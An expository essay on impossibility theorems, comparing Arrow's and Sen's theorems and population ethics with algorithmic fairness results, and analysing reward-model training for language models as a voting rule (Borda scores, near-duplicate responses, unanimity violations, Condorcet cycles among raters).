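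An employer can meet the usual fairness criteria and still discriminate. Suppose it hires men and women at equal rates and with equal error rates, but rejects every mother of young children while hiring many fathers. An auditor would find this only by thinking to compare mothers with fathers. Raghavan suggests using fairness measures to detect particular problems rather than to certify that a model is fair. When base rates differ, any imperfect tool will fail at least one of the standard tests, so someone still has to judge whether that failure wrongs the people it affects.

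## What the theorems share, and whether the fairness results belong with Arrow's

Writers on algorithmic fairness often compare the field's impossibility results to Arrow's theorem. The comparison suggests that a way to avoid one impossibility might also avoid the other, but that depends on how the proofs work.

| | Arrow | Sen | Population ethics | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is sought | A rule that turns every profile into an ordering | A rule that turns every profile into a ranking without cycles | One ranking of all possible populations | One score for one dataset |
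| What must vary | People's rankings, across many profiles | Nothing, once one bad profile is allowed | The size and welfare of populations | The base rate, between two groups |
| Decisive step | Power over one pair spreads to every pair and profile | Rights and unanimity form a cycle | The conditions form a cycle | Two equations have only one common solution |
| How often the conflict occurs | Somewhere, for every rule | In every profile where rights and unanimity form a cycle | Somewhere, for every ranking | For every imperfect score, if base rates differ |

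### Verdicts that form a cycle

In Sen's proof, each condition ranks one pair of options, and the rankings form a cycle. The population theorems work the same way, with a longer chain of rankings. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives the general form of what he calls a cyclic impossibility theorem. In a list of possible states of the world, each condition except the last ranks one state at least as high as the state before it. The last condition ranks the first state above the final one, so no ordering can agree with all the conditions.

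Arrow's conditions don't determine enough pairwise rankings within a single profile to form a cycle. In Condorcet's profile, no two options are in the same order on every ballot, so unanimity allows any ranking of A, B and C, and IIA only applies across profiles. The proof therefore has to use the rule's rankings in other profiles too. It uses Condorcet's profile to split a decisive group, but this leads to a dictator only because IIA, unanimity and transitivity extend a group's power over one pair to every other pair and profile.

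Arrow's theorem is still closely connected with cycles. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) generalizes a recent proof by D'Antoni that is built around Condorcet's paradox. Eckersley separates Arrow's theorem from the population theorems for another reason, mistakenly claiming that Arrow's theorem depends on giving voters no incentive to lie. Arrow takes preferences as given, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is the one that concerns false ballots.

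### An identity with no ranking in it

The fairness proofs involve no ranking of options. The proof for risk scores uses one equation for each group, which *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) presents as a straight line. The line's slope depends only on the group's base rate, so groups with different base rates have different lines, which cross only at perfect prediction.

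*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) notes that such proofs need only the basic axioms of probability and Bayes' theorem. Patty and Penn, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, explain why the result nevertheless surprises people. The positive predictive value and the true positive rate have the same numerator, the number of people a tool correctly flags. The first divides it by the number of people flagged, and the second by the number of people with the outcome. People can easily confuse the two and expect that equalizing one will equalize the other.

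A conflict over homeless services has the same form. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, measure how well a service suits a household by the household's chance of leaving homelessness successfully. One fairness criterion requires two groups to have the same average improvement over each household's worst service. Another requires them to have the same average shortfall from each household's best service. For any household, the improvement and the shortfall add up to the difference between its best and worst services. Suppose this difference averages 30 percentage points in one group and 10 in the other. If both groups improve by an average of 5 points, their average shortfalls are 25 and 5. No allocation can equalize both measures, whatever services are available. In records from a regional homeless system,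 the actual allocation favored households with children by one measure and households without children by the other.

Mashiat and colleagues' proof only adds and subtracts averages, though they describe their results as reminiscent of Arrow's theorem. Allowing cycles or leaving some options unranked would affect neither their proof nor the proof about risk scores.

### How often the conflict occurs

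Arrow's theorem implies that every rule violates at least one of its conditions, but where the violation occurs depends on the rule. Majority voting fails when a profile produces a cycle. The Borda count never produces a cycle, and its violation of IIA appears only when we compare its results for two profiles. Sen's conflict is easier to locate because, once the rights are assigned, we can list the profiles on which every rule fails. Prude and Lewd's profile would not be on the list if each cared only about their own reading. In population ethics, every ranking violates some condition, but perhaps only when comparing populations that nobody will ever have to choose between.

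Under the fairness theorem, a violation is much harder to avoid by luck, because it occurs on the dataset that the score is for. A court that fails to find a fair score for this year's defendants will fail again next year unless the base rates become equal or prediction becomes perfect.

The violation may be small, however. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues that doing well on several measures at once is much easier than researchers had believed. The conflict can also disappear when there are more than two outcomes, as it did for the two classes whose exam marks never overlapped. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett give a case with eight outcomes, all of which occur in both groups. Suppose each person takes three tests, and the outcome is the exact sequence of passes and fails. People in one group pass each test with probability 1/2,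 and people in the other with probability 1/4. Predicting only the number of passes satisfies separation, because people with the same sequence always get the same prediction. It also satisfies sufficiency, because a person with one pass is equally likely to have passed the first, second or third test in either group. But the prediction is not perfect, because it does not show which test that person passed.

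### Do the results form one family?

Patty and Penn group the fairness theorem with those of Arrow, Sen, and Gibbard and Satterthwaite. They describe an impossibility theorem as a proof that nothing can meet conditions A and B together unless special circumstance C holds. They warn readers that this does not just mean that meeting both is difficult or rare. The warning is correct, but Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet its conditions across all preference profiles, while the fairness theorem shows that, outside the special circumstances, no score can meet its conditions even on a single dataset.

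A better argument for a single family is that each theorem can be stated as a minimal inconsistent list, in which dropping any one condition makes the rest compatible. The fairness conditions have this property too. Take base rates of 50% and 20% again:

- Without calibration, a tool can give everyone a score of 0.5. Both balance conditions then hold.
- Without balance for people who lack the outcome, it can give everyone in the first group 0.5. In the second group, it gives 0.5 to 40% of people, half of whom have the outcome, and 0 to the rest, none of whom do. The score is calibrated, and everyone with the outcome gets 0.5.
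- Without balance for people who have the outcome, it can give everyone in the second group 0.2. In the first, it gives 1 to 37.5% of people, all of whom have the outcome, and 0.2 to the rest, a fifth of whom do. The score is calibrated, and everyone without the outcome gets 0.2.

One can also look for the largest sets of compatible conditions. *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* identifies 12 such sets from a list of common fairness definitions, seven with two definitions and five with three. Adding any other definition from the list to one of these sets would make it inconsistent.

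This resemblance is real but tells us little, because any finite list of inconsistent requirements contains a minimal inconsistent subset. The requirements that a rectangular room be 3 metres wide, 4 metres long and 20 square metres in area conflict only when taken together, and nobody would compare them with Arrow's theorem. Eckersley's explanation, that impossibility in ethics comes from competing objectives, is similarly broad. It fits the fairness results even though they lack the cyclic form he defines.

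Fairness criteria also differ from Arrow's conditions in subject matter. Unanimity concerns what people want, while equal error rates concern a statistical relationship between decisions and outcomes. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, show how far equal error rates can diverge from what people want. Suppose a doctor knows only which of two equally large groups each patient belongs to, and 90% of the first group need treatment but only 10% of the second do. Treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second is right for 90% of patients in each. But equal error rates require the doctor to treat the same share of both groups, which leaves at least one group worse off and neither better off. Someone who cared more about equality of welfare between the groups would object even more strongly.

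Liang and Lu prove that for every designer who maximizes accuracy under one of four common fairness constraints, and every designer who maximizes social welfare, there is some population for which they choose differently. The two can still agree on some populations. If 90% of both groups needed treatment, for example, both designers could treat everyone. The result is good evidence that fairness criteria are not conditions on how to combine people's interests. That alone would not exclude the fairness results from the same family as Arrow's theorem, since population axiologies don't combine preferences either. The difference between the proofs is a stronger reason to exclude them.

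### Can the conflict disappear over time?

Otto Sahlgren argues in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) that collective efforts could eventually make both fairness criteria achievable, which would be another difference between the theorems. Erman, Furendal and Möller explain in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* that the argument uses a distinction from political philosophy between hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, cannot be lifted. Soft constraints, such as institutions, money and motivation, make an outcome more or less likely and can change. The fairness theorem is a matter of logic, but it applies only where base rates differ, and only soft constraints prevent those rates from being equal. Meeting both criteria may therefore be infeasible now but feasible later. Sahlgren also thinks equal base rates are easier to reach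 in a restricted local setting than across the whole population that a general model has to cover.

Arrow's theorem has no such exception for a change in society. If citizens' views became more alike, majority voting might stop producing cycles, but a rule with an unrestricted domain would still have to rank the options for preference profiles that no longer occurred. Social reform can do even less about the population theorems, which cover populations that will never exist.

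Erman and colleagues welcome Sahlgren's approach but doubt how much it can settle. They argue that almost any ideal is achievable in a small enough setting, and that society might be fairer overall with a widely used tool that fails one criterion than with a local tool that meets both. They also note that "later" could mean next year or the distant future. These objections seem right. Sahlgren gives a reason to work on the causes of unequal base rates, but a judge still needs to know how to use the scores of today's defendants.

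Equal base rates may not be enough either, as a model in Patty and Penn's article shows. Suppose half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job are qualified. A test gives a clear and correct answer for 80% of men but only 40% of women, and gives no information about the rest. The employer hires everyone whom the test shows to be qualified, nobody whom it shows to be unqualified, and some share of those with unclear results. If the employer hires the same share of unqualified men and unqualified women, the share of qualified men it hires is 40 percentage points higher than the share of qualified women. Under the theorem, equal base rates make the criteria compatible in principle, but an employer using a particular test may still be unable to meet them without ignoring some of the information it provides.

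Research on statistical discrimination, however, supports Sahlgren's view that base rates can change. This research studies how rational decisions under uncertainty can produce unequal outcomes. In one line of it, which goes back to a 1973 paper by Arrow, an employer who expects few people in a group to be qualified demands a higher test score from them. Training then becomes less worthwhile for them, so fewer of them train, and the employer's expectation comes true. Two groups that start out identical can end up with different base rates. In such cases the decision rule helps create the gap that makes the fairness criteria conflict.

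The fairness results are best treated as a separate family. Arrow's and Sen's theorems and the population theorems all depend on requirements that a ranking must meet. The fairness results depend on arithmetic and a fact about two groups, so changing the requirements on rankings does not resolve them.

### Ranking models by several fairness measures

A company choosing between hiring models can still face a problem of Arrow's kind. Suppose it wants to rank three models by how equally they treat two groups, and measures the gap between the groups in three ways:

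| Model | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in false negative rate | Gap in positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| B | 4 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| C | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |

Each measure ranks the models, as a voter ranks candidates. A ranks above B on two of the three measures, B above C on two, and C above A on two. If the company wants a rule that uses only these rankings and works for any results, Arrow's theorem applies. The company could add up the gaps instead, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give a point of one gap relative to a point of another.

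In *Beyond Arrow* (2026), Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues study this problem with measures of accuracy and efficiency instead of fairness. They use published results for 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

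But across 198,702 combinations of subject, models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. We would expect this from a conflict of Arrow's kind, which may be uncommon even if examples are easy to find. The figure is high partly because some measures are nearly copies of one another. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but 80.84% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

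Averaging each model's ranks, as the Borda count does, avoids cycles but brings back the problem of spoilers. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third among 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, dropped it to fifth, behind two models it had beaten. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals like this in 44 subjects. They also point out that Arrow's theorem does not strictly apply to a fixed benchmark, because its results supply only some of the possible profiles. The theorem does apply to someone who must choose a ranking rule before seeing any results and can't rule out any pattern in them.

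## Giving up or weakening a condition

The most direct way to avoid an impossibility is to drop one condition and keep the rest. Sen proposed dropping unanimity in some cases. In voting, people usually drop independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which allows the Borda count. Developers who train a reward model in the standard way also drop IIA, whether or not they mean to.

### Why reward models rank by Borda score

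A response's Borda score is its average rate of winning against the other responses. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by this score. They assume an ideal case, in which the developers know what share of annotators prefers each response to each other one, and the model can give every response any reward. In outline:

1. At the best fit, no small change to any reward makes the recorded choices more probable. Calculus shows that this happens only when each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.
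2. If we count a response's comparison with itself as a tie, one formula turns any response's reward into its predicted average win rate, and a higher reward always gives a higher rate.
3. So a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found step 1's equation in the 1920s. To see what the equation does, suppose the five voters from the earlier Borda example are annotators. Three rank x, y, z and two rank y, z, x.

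| | Actual share | Share predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer x to y | 60% | 42% |
| Prefer x to z | 60% | 78% |
| Prefer y to z | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong, but the averages are right: 70% for y, 60% for x and 20% for z. The model therefore gives y the highest reward, although most annotators prefer x to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats such results as a failure of alignment. That judgment seems hasty, because no annotator ranks y last, while two in five rank x last. Borda scores favor widely acceptable responses, which may be what a developer wants, though critics say this rewards blandness.

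Many developers replace the annotators' split on each pair with a single majority label before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the example, x would then come first, so a step that looks like cleaning noisy data can change which response wins.

### Near-duplicate responses

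Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and these copies can change the Borda count's ranking. In the earlier Condorcet cycle of three equal camps, A, B and C get the same reward because each wins half its comparisons. Now add D, a paraphrase of C that annotators like exactly as much. B beats both C and D by two to one, so its average win rate rises to 56%. A loses to both, so its average falls to 44%. B now has the highest reward, although no annotator has changed their preferences among A, B and C.

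*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, proves that standard reward training has this weakness. To fix it, the paper proposes weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. C and D would then share roughly the weight that C had alone, and the three-way tie would return. When the researchers trained neural networks with both methods, near-duplicates affected the standard one significantly more.

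The repair works only as well as its measure of similarity. Two medical answers that differ only by a decimal point in the dose are nearly identical as text, but treating them as copies would be a mistake. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that annotators' preferences change only gradually as responses change.

### Ranking a response below one that everyone likes less

The Borda count at least satisfies unanimity. Real reward models may not, because they calculate rewards from features of the text. This lets them score responses that no annotator has seen, but it also means they cannot set each response's reward independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. It proves that Bradley-Terry training, and a broad class of similar methods, can give one response a lower reward than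 another even when every annotator prefers the first.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens with an example that needs only one annotator. In the version below, which uses specific numbers, the annotator values a response at half its first feature plus its second.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Annotator's value | Learned reward |
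|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | -0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | about -0.01 |

Suppose the squares of the model's two weights must add to 1, so that a larger weight on one feature leaves less for the other. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the others almost entirely in the first feature. The best fit therefore puts almost all the weight on that feature, and c ends up below b although the annotator prefers c.

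In real training, disagreement among annotators can keep the weights small even without an explicit limit. When annotators are divided over a pair, a large reward gap in either direction fits some of their choices very badly.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can remain with a more flexible model, where the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with limits on its parameters. Their proofs don't show how often a large reward model fails in this way. Large groups of annotators are also rarely unanimous. But some developers have responses judged by a few written principles, and Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. Violating unanimity could then mean giving the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

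### Repairs to reward training

Ge and colleagues recovered unanimity by replacing the usual training objective with a version of Copeland's rule. Researchers have since looked for repairs that fit more easily into ordinary training. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) changes the loss function, which sets the penalty for each wrong prediction. The standard penalty keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, but the paper's losses level off, so each comparison the model contradicts adds about the same penalty.

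One of these losses imitates the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. In the example with five annotators, the ranking x, y, z contradicts 4 of the 15 comparisons and y, x, z contradicts 5, so x comes first. An and colleagues present another loss as an imitation of Copeland's rule, but this is doubtful. They prove only that it follows the majority on one pair at a time, which the standard loss also does. Because their loss levels off, over many responses it comes close to counting contradicted comparisons, as the Kemeny rule does.

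Hollender and Kraiczy suggest changing the data instead. If the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction in feature space and are all the same size, no feature dominates the fit. Under some further assumptions, a weighted-sum reward then satisfies unanimity, though it can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority rankings less often than Bradley-Terry training with the same kind of reward. The paper calls for a more efficient version for large numbers of responses.

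None of this work restores IIA. An and colleagues list every rule they compare as violating it, so developers can choose only what they gain by giving it up.

### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

In population ethics, people most often propose dropping the condition that a good theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The philosopher Michael Huemer defended the conclusion in 2008, partly by arguing that intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. Few people feel much difference between a billion lives and a trillion, although a trillion is a thousand times as many. In a 2021 joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*, 29 researchers held that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Agreeing with the statement does not require accepting the conclusion itself.

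Spears and Budolfson go further and argue that no plausible theory avoids the conclusion, including those that philosophers usually credit with avoiding it, so avoiding it cannot count in a theory's favor. Average utilitarianism, for example, implies the version described earlier, about adding people to a miserable population.

Critical-level views have a related implication. If the critical level is 5, adding a thousand people at level 100 is worth 95,000. Raising a hundred million existing people from level 3 to level 3.001 is worth 100,000, so on this view gains that nobody would notice are better than adding a thousand excellent lives.

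A defender of these theories can reply that the original conclusion compared whole populations. Someone can find that comparison repugnant and still think that a miserable world is a special case, or that tiny gains to existing people differ from drab new lives. The reply has some force, but it makes the intuition narrower than it first seemed. Someone who objects to trading excellent lives for a vast number of drab ones would presumably object regardless of who else existed.

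Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, prove that a large class of theories can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by implying the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. The class includes critical-level views and theories that behave like total utilitarianism for small populations and like average utilitarianism for large ones. Suppose a million people at welfare level 100 is a large enough population for a theory of the second kind to behave like average utilitarianism. Adding one person at level -100 is then better than adding a million people at level 1, because the first barely changes the average and the second cuts it to about 50.

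The proof assumes that when enough people are at one welfare level, any fixed group at other levels makes almost no difference to how good the population is. Spears and Budolfson rely on a slightly stronger assumption of the same kind. Some theories reject it and avoid both conclusions, but they have serious faults of their own:

- Sider's theory gives the most weight to the best-off person and less to each person below. If each weight is half the one before, one person at 18 and another at 1 are worth 18.5, while two people at 10 are worth only 15. The theory prefers the first pair, which has both a lower total and more inequality.
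- Some theories judge a population of two or more by its worst-off member. They rank two people at level 2 above a billion people at level 100 and one at level 1.

Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is reasonable, but it is not enough to escape Arrhenius's sixth theorem. A total utilitarian also has to give up Weak Quality Addition and accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Many people who could accept a huge population of drab lives would object to adding terrible lives to it.

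Spears and Budolfson think policymakers can leave open which population theory is right, because different theories have more similar implications for policy than people generally recognize.

### Keeping one fairness criterion

If calibration and equal error rates conflict, one response is to argue that only one of them matters. Long (2020) makes this argument against equal false positive rates in *Fairness in machine learning*. Suppose a teacher marks papers from two sections of a course, and 80% of the Bs given in each section are correct.

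| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers wrongly given a B | 10% | 40% |

A student in section 2 who wrongly gets a B complains that this mistake was four times as likely there as in section 1. Long replies that the student has no reason to wish to have been in section 1, because the teacher used the same procedure in both sections. If being in section 2 did not make the student worse off, the unequal error rates are not a sign of unfairness to that section.

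This depends on why the teacher misjudged so many of section 2's A papers. If those papers were closer to the borderline, the student's paper would have received the same B in section 1, and Long is right. But the teacher may have expected less of section 2 and so marked doubtful papers down. The same paper might then have received an A in section 1, and the student would have good reason to prefer that section, even though the grades are equally reliable in both.

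Long's other argument is more convincing. Suppose a city uses risk scores to give money, instead of jail time, to people likely to be rearrested. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher cutoff for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid. It is hard to see how fairness could require that.

Long thinks calibration is necessary, at least once a court has set the right cutoffs. If a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but a 60% risk for Black defendants, a judge who detains everyone with an 8 is in effect using a lower cutoff for Black defendants. Long allows different cutoffs if detention does more harm to one group, but not merely because base rates differ.

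Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the score. Suppose a film service predicts how likely each user is to enjoy a film, and its predictions are calibrated for women but not for men. Men will watch more films they don't enjoy, which is unfair to them. In a second case, a judge denies parole to everyone labeled high risk. Loi and Heitz assume that the only harm that matters is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. If error rates are equal, men and women who would not reoffend face the same chance of this harm, so neither group is worse off, even if men and women labeled high risk reoffend at different rates.

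The second case depends on averaging the harm only over people who would not reoffend. Suppose the judge wrongly denies parole to 20% of them in each group. If 50% of one group and 80% of the other would not reoffend, the judge wrongly denies parole to 10% of everyone in the first group and 16% of everyone in the second. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that the harm may then be unequal. Still, their examples are good evidence against treating either criterion as a requirement in every case.

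### Which criteria fit together

Someone who does not want to settle for one criterion can choose one of the 12 maximal sets mentioned earlier, which Defrance and De Bie (2023) derived from seven common criteria for yes-or-no decisions. One of these criteria equalizes the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged people who turn out to have the outcome. Simple algebra shows what each of the five sets of three criteria requires of an imperfect tool when base rates differ:

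| Equal in both groups | What follows |
|---|---|
| Selection rate, false negative rate, false positive rate | Flags carry no information about the outcome |
| False negative rate, false positive rate, accuracy | The two error rates must equal each other |
| False negative rate, positive predictive value, ratio of false negatives to false positives | False positive rates differ |
| False positive rate, false omission rate, ratio of false negatives to false positives | False negative rates differ |
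| Positive predictive value, false omission rate, accuracy | Flagged and unflagged people are classified correctly equally often |

A tool can satisfy the first set, but only if it is no more useful than flagging people at random. In the third and fourth sets, the last criterion follows from the other two, so it adds no further restriction. A useful tool can satisfy the second or fifth set, but each fixes the balance between the tool's two kinds of error. A court that thinks wrongful detention is much worse than wrongful release could not use the second set, because the court would need a false positive rate lower than the false negative rate.

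### A calibrated score with equal error rates for decisions

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues asks for calibration and balance in the same score. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, weaken this by asking for calibration of the score but equal error rates only for the decisions based on it. Take the tool from earlier that flags 80% of people with the outcome and 20% of people without it, in groups with base rates of 50% and 20%. Give everyone a score equal to the share of people with the outcome among those in their group whom the tool treated the same way:

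| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Score of flagged people | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Score of everyone else | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |

The scores are calibrated, and applying a cutoff of 0.4 to both groups reproduces the tool's decisions, which have equal error rates across the groups. The balance conditions still fail, because people with the outcome have an average score of 0.68 in one group and about 0.41 in the other.

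This works whenever some tool with equal error rates is accurate enough that, in both groups, the share of people with the outcome is at least the cutoff among those flagged and below it among those not flagged. More informative data makes such a tool easier to find. Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to the Broward County scores with a cutoff of 0.54, and it removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

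They also simulated a lender, using survey data on whether people could pay their rent and bills. Using the most accurate score, the lender approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1% of those with less. Their method made both figures 72.7% and raised the lender's losses by about 3%. Leaving out sensitive information, a common alternative, raised losses by about 14% and lowered approval rates for creditworthy applicants in both groups.

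A flagged person still has an 80% chance of the outcome in one group and a 50% chance in the other. The method also withholds information by design, since a decision-maker who saw the most accurate scores would treat some people differently. It may assign scores partly at random, so two people with the same record can get different scores.

The decision-maker also has to use the expected cutoff. If a judge in the example used 0.6 instead of 0.4, nobody in the second group would be flagged, while decisions about the first group would stay the same. Reich and Vijaykumar can design scores that work for a range of cutoffs, but these scores are less accurate and may not exist if the range is wide. The method therefore suits a single lender with a fixed policy better than a court system whose judges each decide how much risk to accept.

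## Restricting the cases a rule must handle

Besides dropping a condition on what a rule does with its inputs, one can limit the inputs themselves, which is called a domain restriction. Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible profile of preferences. If some profiles never occur, majority voting may meet all the other conditions on those that remain. Assuming that nobody has meddlesome preferences avoids Sen's paradox in the same way. A domain restriction does no harm if the excluded cases never arise, but someone has to check that they don't.

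### Single-peaked preferences and the median

The best-known restriction is to single-peaked preferences, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. All voters must place the options in the same order along a line, and on each side of their favorite they must prefer closer options to more distant ones. Each voter's favorite can be anywhere on the line.

Suppose five colleagues vote on the office temperature, and their favorites are 18, 19, 21, 22 and 24 degrees. The median favorite, 21, beats every other temperature. The three people whose favorites are 21, 22 and 24 vote for 21 over anything lower, and the three whose favorites are 18, 19 and 21 vote for it over anything higher.

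In a ranking of all the thermostat settings, 21 comes first. With 21 removed, preferences among the remaining settings are still single-peaked, so one of them beats all the others and comes second. Repeating this step produces a ranking in which each setting beats every setting below it, so the majorities cannot form a cycle. The argument requires an odd number of voters, because ties can break transitivity. For example, if one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks b, c, a, then a ties with both b and c, although both voters prefer b to c.

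Single-peakedness also avoids the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. If each colleague reports a favorite and the office uses the median, the person who wants 18 gains nothing by asking for 10, because the median stays at 21. Asking for more than 21 could only raise the median.

### Value-restricted and group-separable preferences

Sen found a more general condition, value restriction, in 1966. Preferences meet it if every set of three options includes one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. Condorcet's profile fails this test because A, B and C each come first, second and last once.

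Checking sets of three is enough because any longer majority cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and the cycle continues through other options back to a. If c beats a, these three form a cycle. If a beats c, leaving out b gives a shorter cycle, and repeating the argument eventually gives a cycle of three.

Single-peaked preferences are value-restricted because, of any three points on the line, nobody ranks the middle one last. Group-separable preferences are value-restricted for a different reason. Any set of three or more options can be split into two groups so that each voter ranks one whole group above the other, though voters may disagree about which group is better. For example, if each voter ranks two Thai restaurants either both above or both below an Italian one, nobody ranks the Italian restaurant second.

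These restrictions exclude most rankings. Eight options have 40,320 possible rankings, of which only 128 are single-peaked on a given line. According to *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026), the largest set of any kind that rules out cycles for eight options contains 224 rankings. A group of voters whose rankings don't all belong to such a set can still avoid a cycle, but isn't guaranteed to.

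### Why two dimensions bring the cycles back

Suppose three residents vote on a city budget for parks and buses. Under budget A, the city spends 1 million on parks and 1 million on buses. The amounts are 5 million and 1 million under B, and 3 million and 4 million under C. Each resident has an ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it on a graph of the two amounts.

| Resident | Ideal spending on parks | Ideal spending on buses | Ranking |
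|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | C, A, B |

This is Condorcet's profile, even though each resident's preferences are as orderly as those of the colleagues with the thermostat. Separate votes on parks and buses would produce a budget of 2 for each, because 2 is the median in both votes. But residents 1 and 2 would both rather spend 2.5 on parks and 1.5 on buses.

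Whatever the current budget is, a majority would vote to replace it. The three residents' ideal budgets form the corners of a triangle. No budget lies on all three sides, so there is always a side that the current budget is not on. Moving to the nearest point on that side brings the budget closer to the ideals at both ends, so two of the three residents would vote for the change.

### When can a reward model follow the majority?

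Responses from a language model can differ in length, tone, accuracy and caution all at once, so there is little reason to expect raters' preferences to be single-peaked. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if no pair of responses is tied, some reward model can give the majority's choice the higher reward on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

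No rewards can reproduce majorities that form a cycle, as the example of the three camps showed. Majorities without a cycle rank the responses from best to worst, and any rewards that decrease down that ranking will reproduce them. Standard training may still choose the wrong rewards, as it did for the five annotators in the Borda example, whose majorities had no cycle.

The chance of a cycle depends on what one assumes about raters. If three raters each pick one of the six strict rankings of three responses independently and at random, 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles produce a cycle, a chance of 1 in 18, or 5.6%. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate sets of three, so the chance of at least one cycle rises to about 44%. With 300 responses, the same calculation gives 99.7%. The true chances are higher, because this calculation ignores all the other sets of three. Liu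 and colleagues prove that with three or more raters, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks at least exponentially as the number of responses grows.

These figures come from a mathematical model, not from surveys of real raters. The model assumes random rankings, but real raters mostly agree that a correct answer is better than gibberish. Liu and colleagues therefore also study a model in which some responses are more popular than others. Each rater builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with chances proportional to fixed weights, so on average two thirds of raters prefer a response of weight 2 to one of weight 1. If the weights stay within fixed limits, a cycle still becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

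But if all the weights differ, an unlimited population of these raters would have no cycles. The response with the larger weight would win every majority contest, and the weights could serve as rewards. Cycles appear because a small panel sometimes reverses a close contest by chance. For a given set of responses, adding enough raters would make cycles rare. This part of the result is therefore a better argument against small panels than against reward models. Liu and colleagues prefer to train directly on pairwise preferences, which can lead a language model to mix several responses when none beats all the others.

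### Has anyone measured cycles among raters?

No published study seems to report how often majorities of human raters form cycles over AI responses, and most datasets are unsuitable for measuring this. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines two datasets in which several people judged the same pair of responses, with four people per pair in one and three to five in the other. But a cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) looks more promising, because at least ten people annotated each of its 2,582 prompts.

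Researchers who design models for cyclic preferences have tended to construct the cycles themselves. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts with responses that already have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It then compares one pair by honesty and the next by helpfulness, keeping the cases where this produces a cycle. The resulting datasets have 216 to 363 examples each. They can be used to test whether a model can learn a cycle, but not to estimate how common cycles are among raters.

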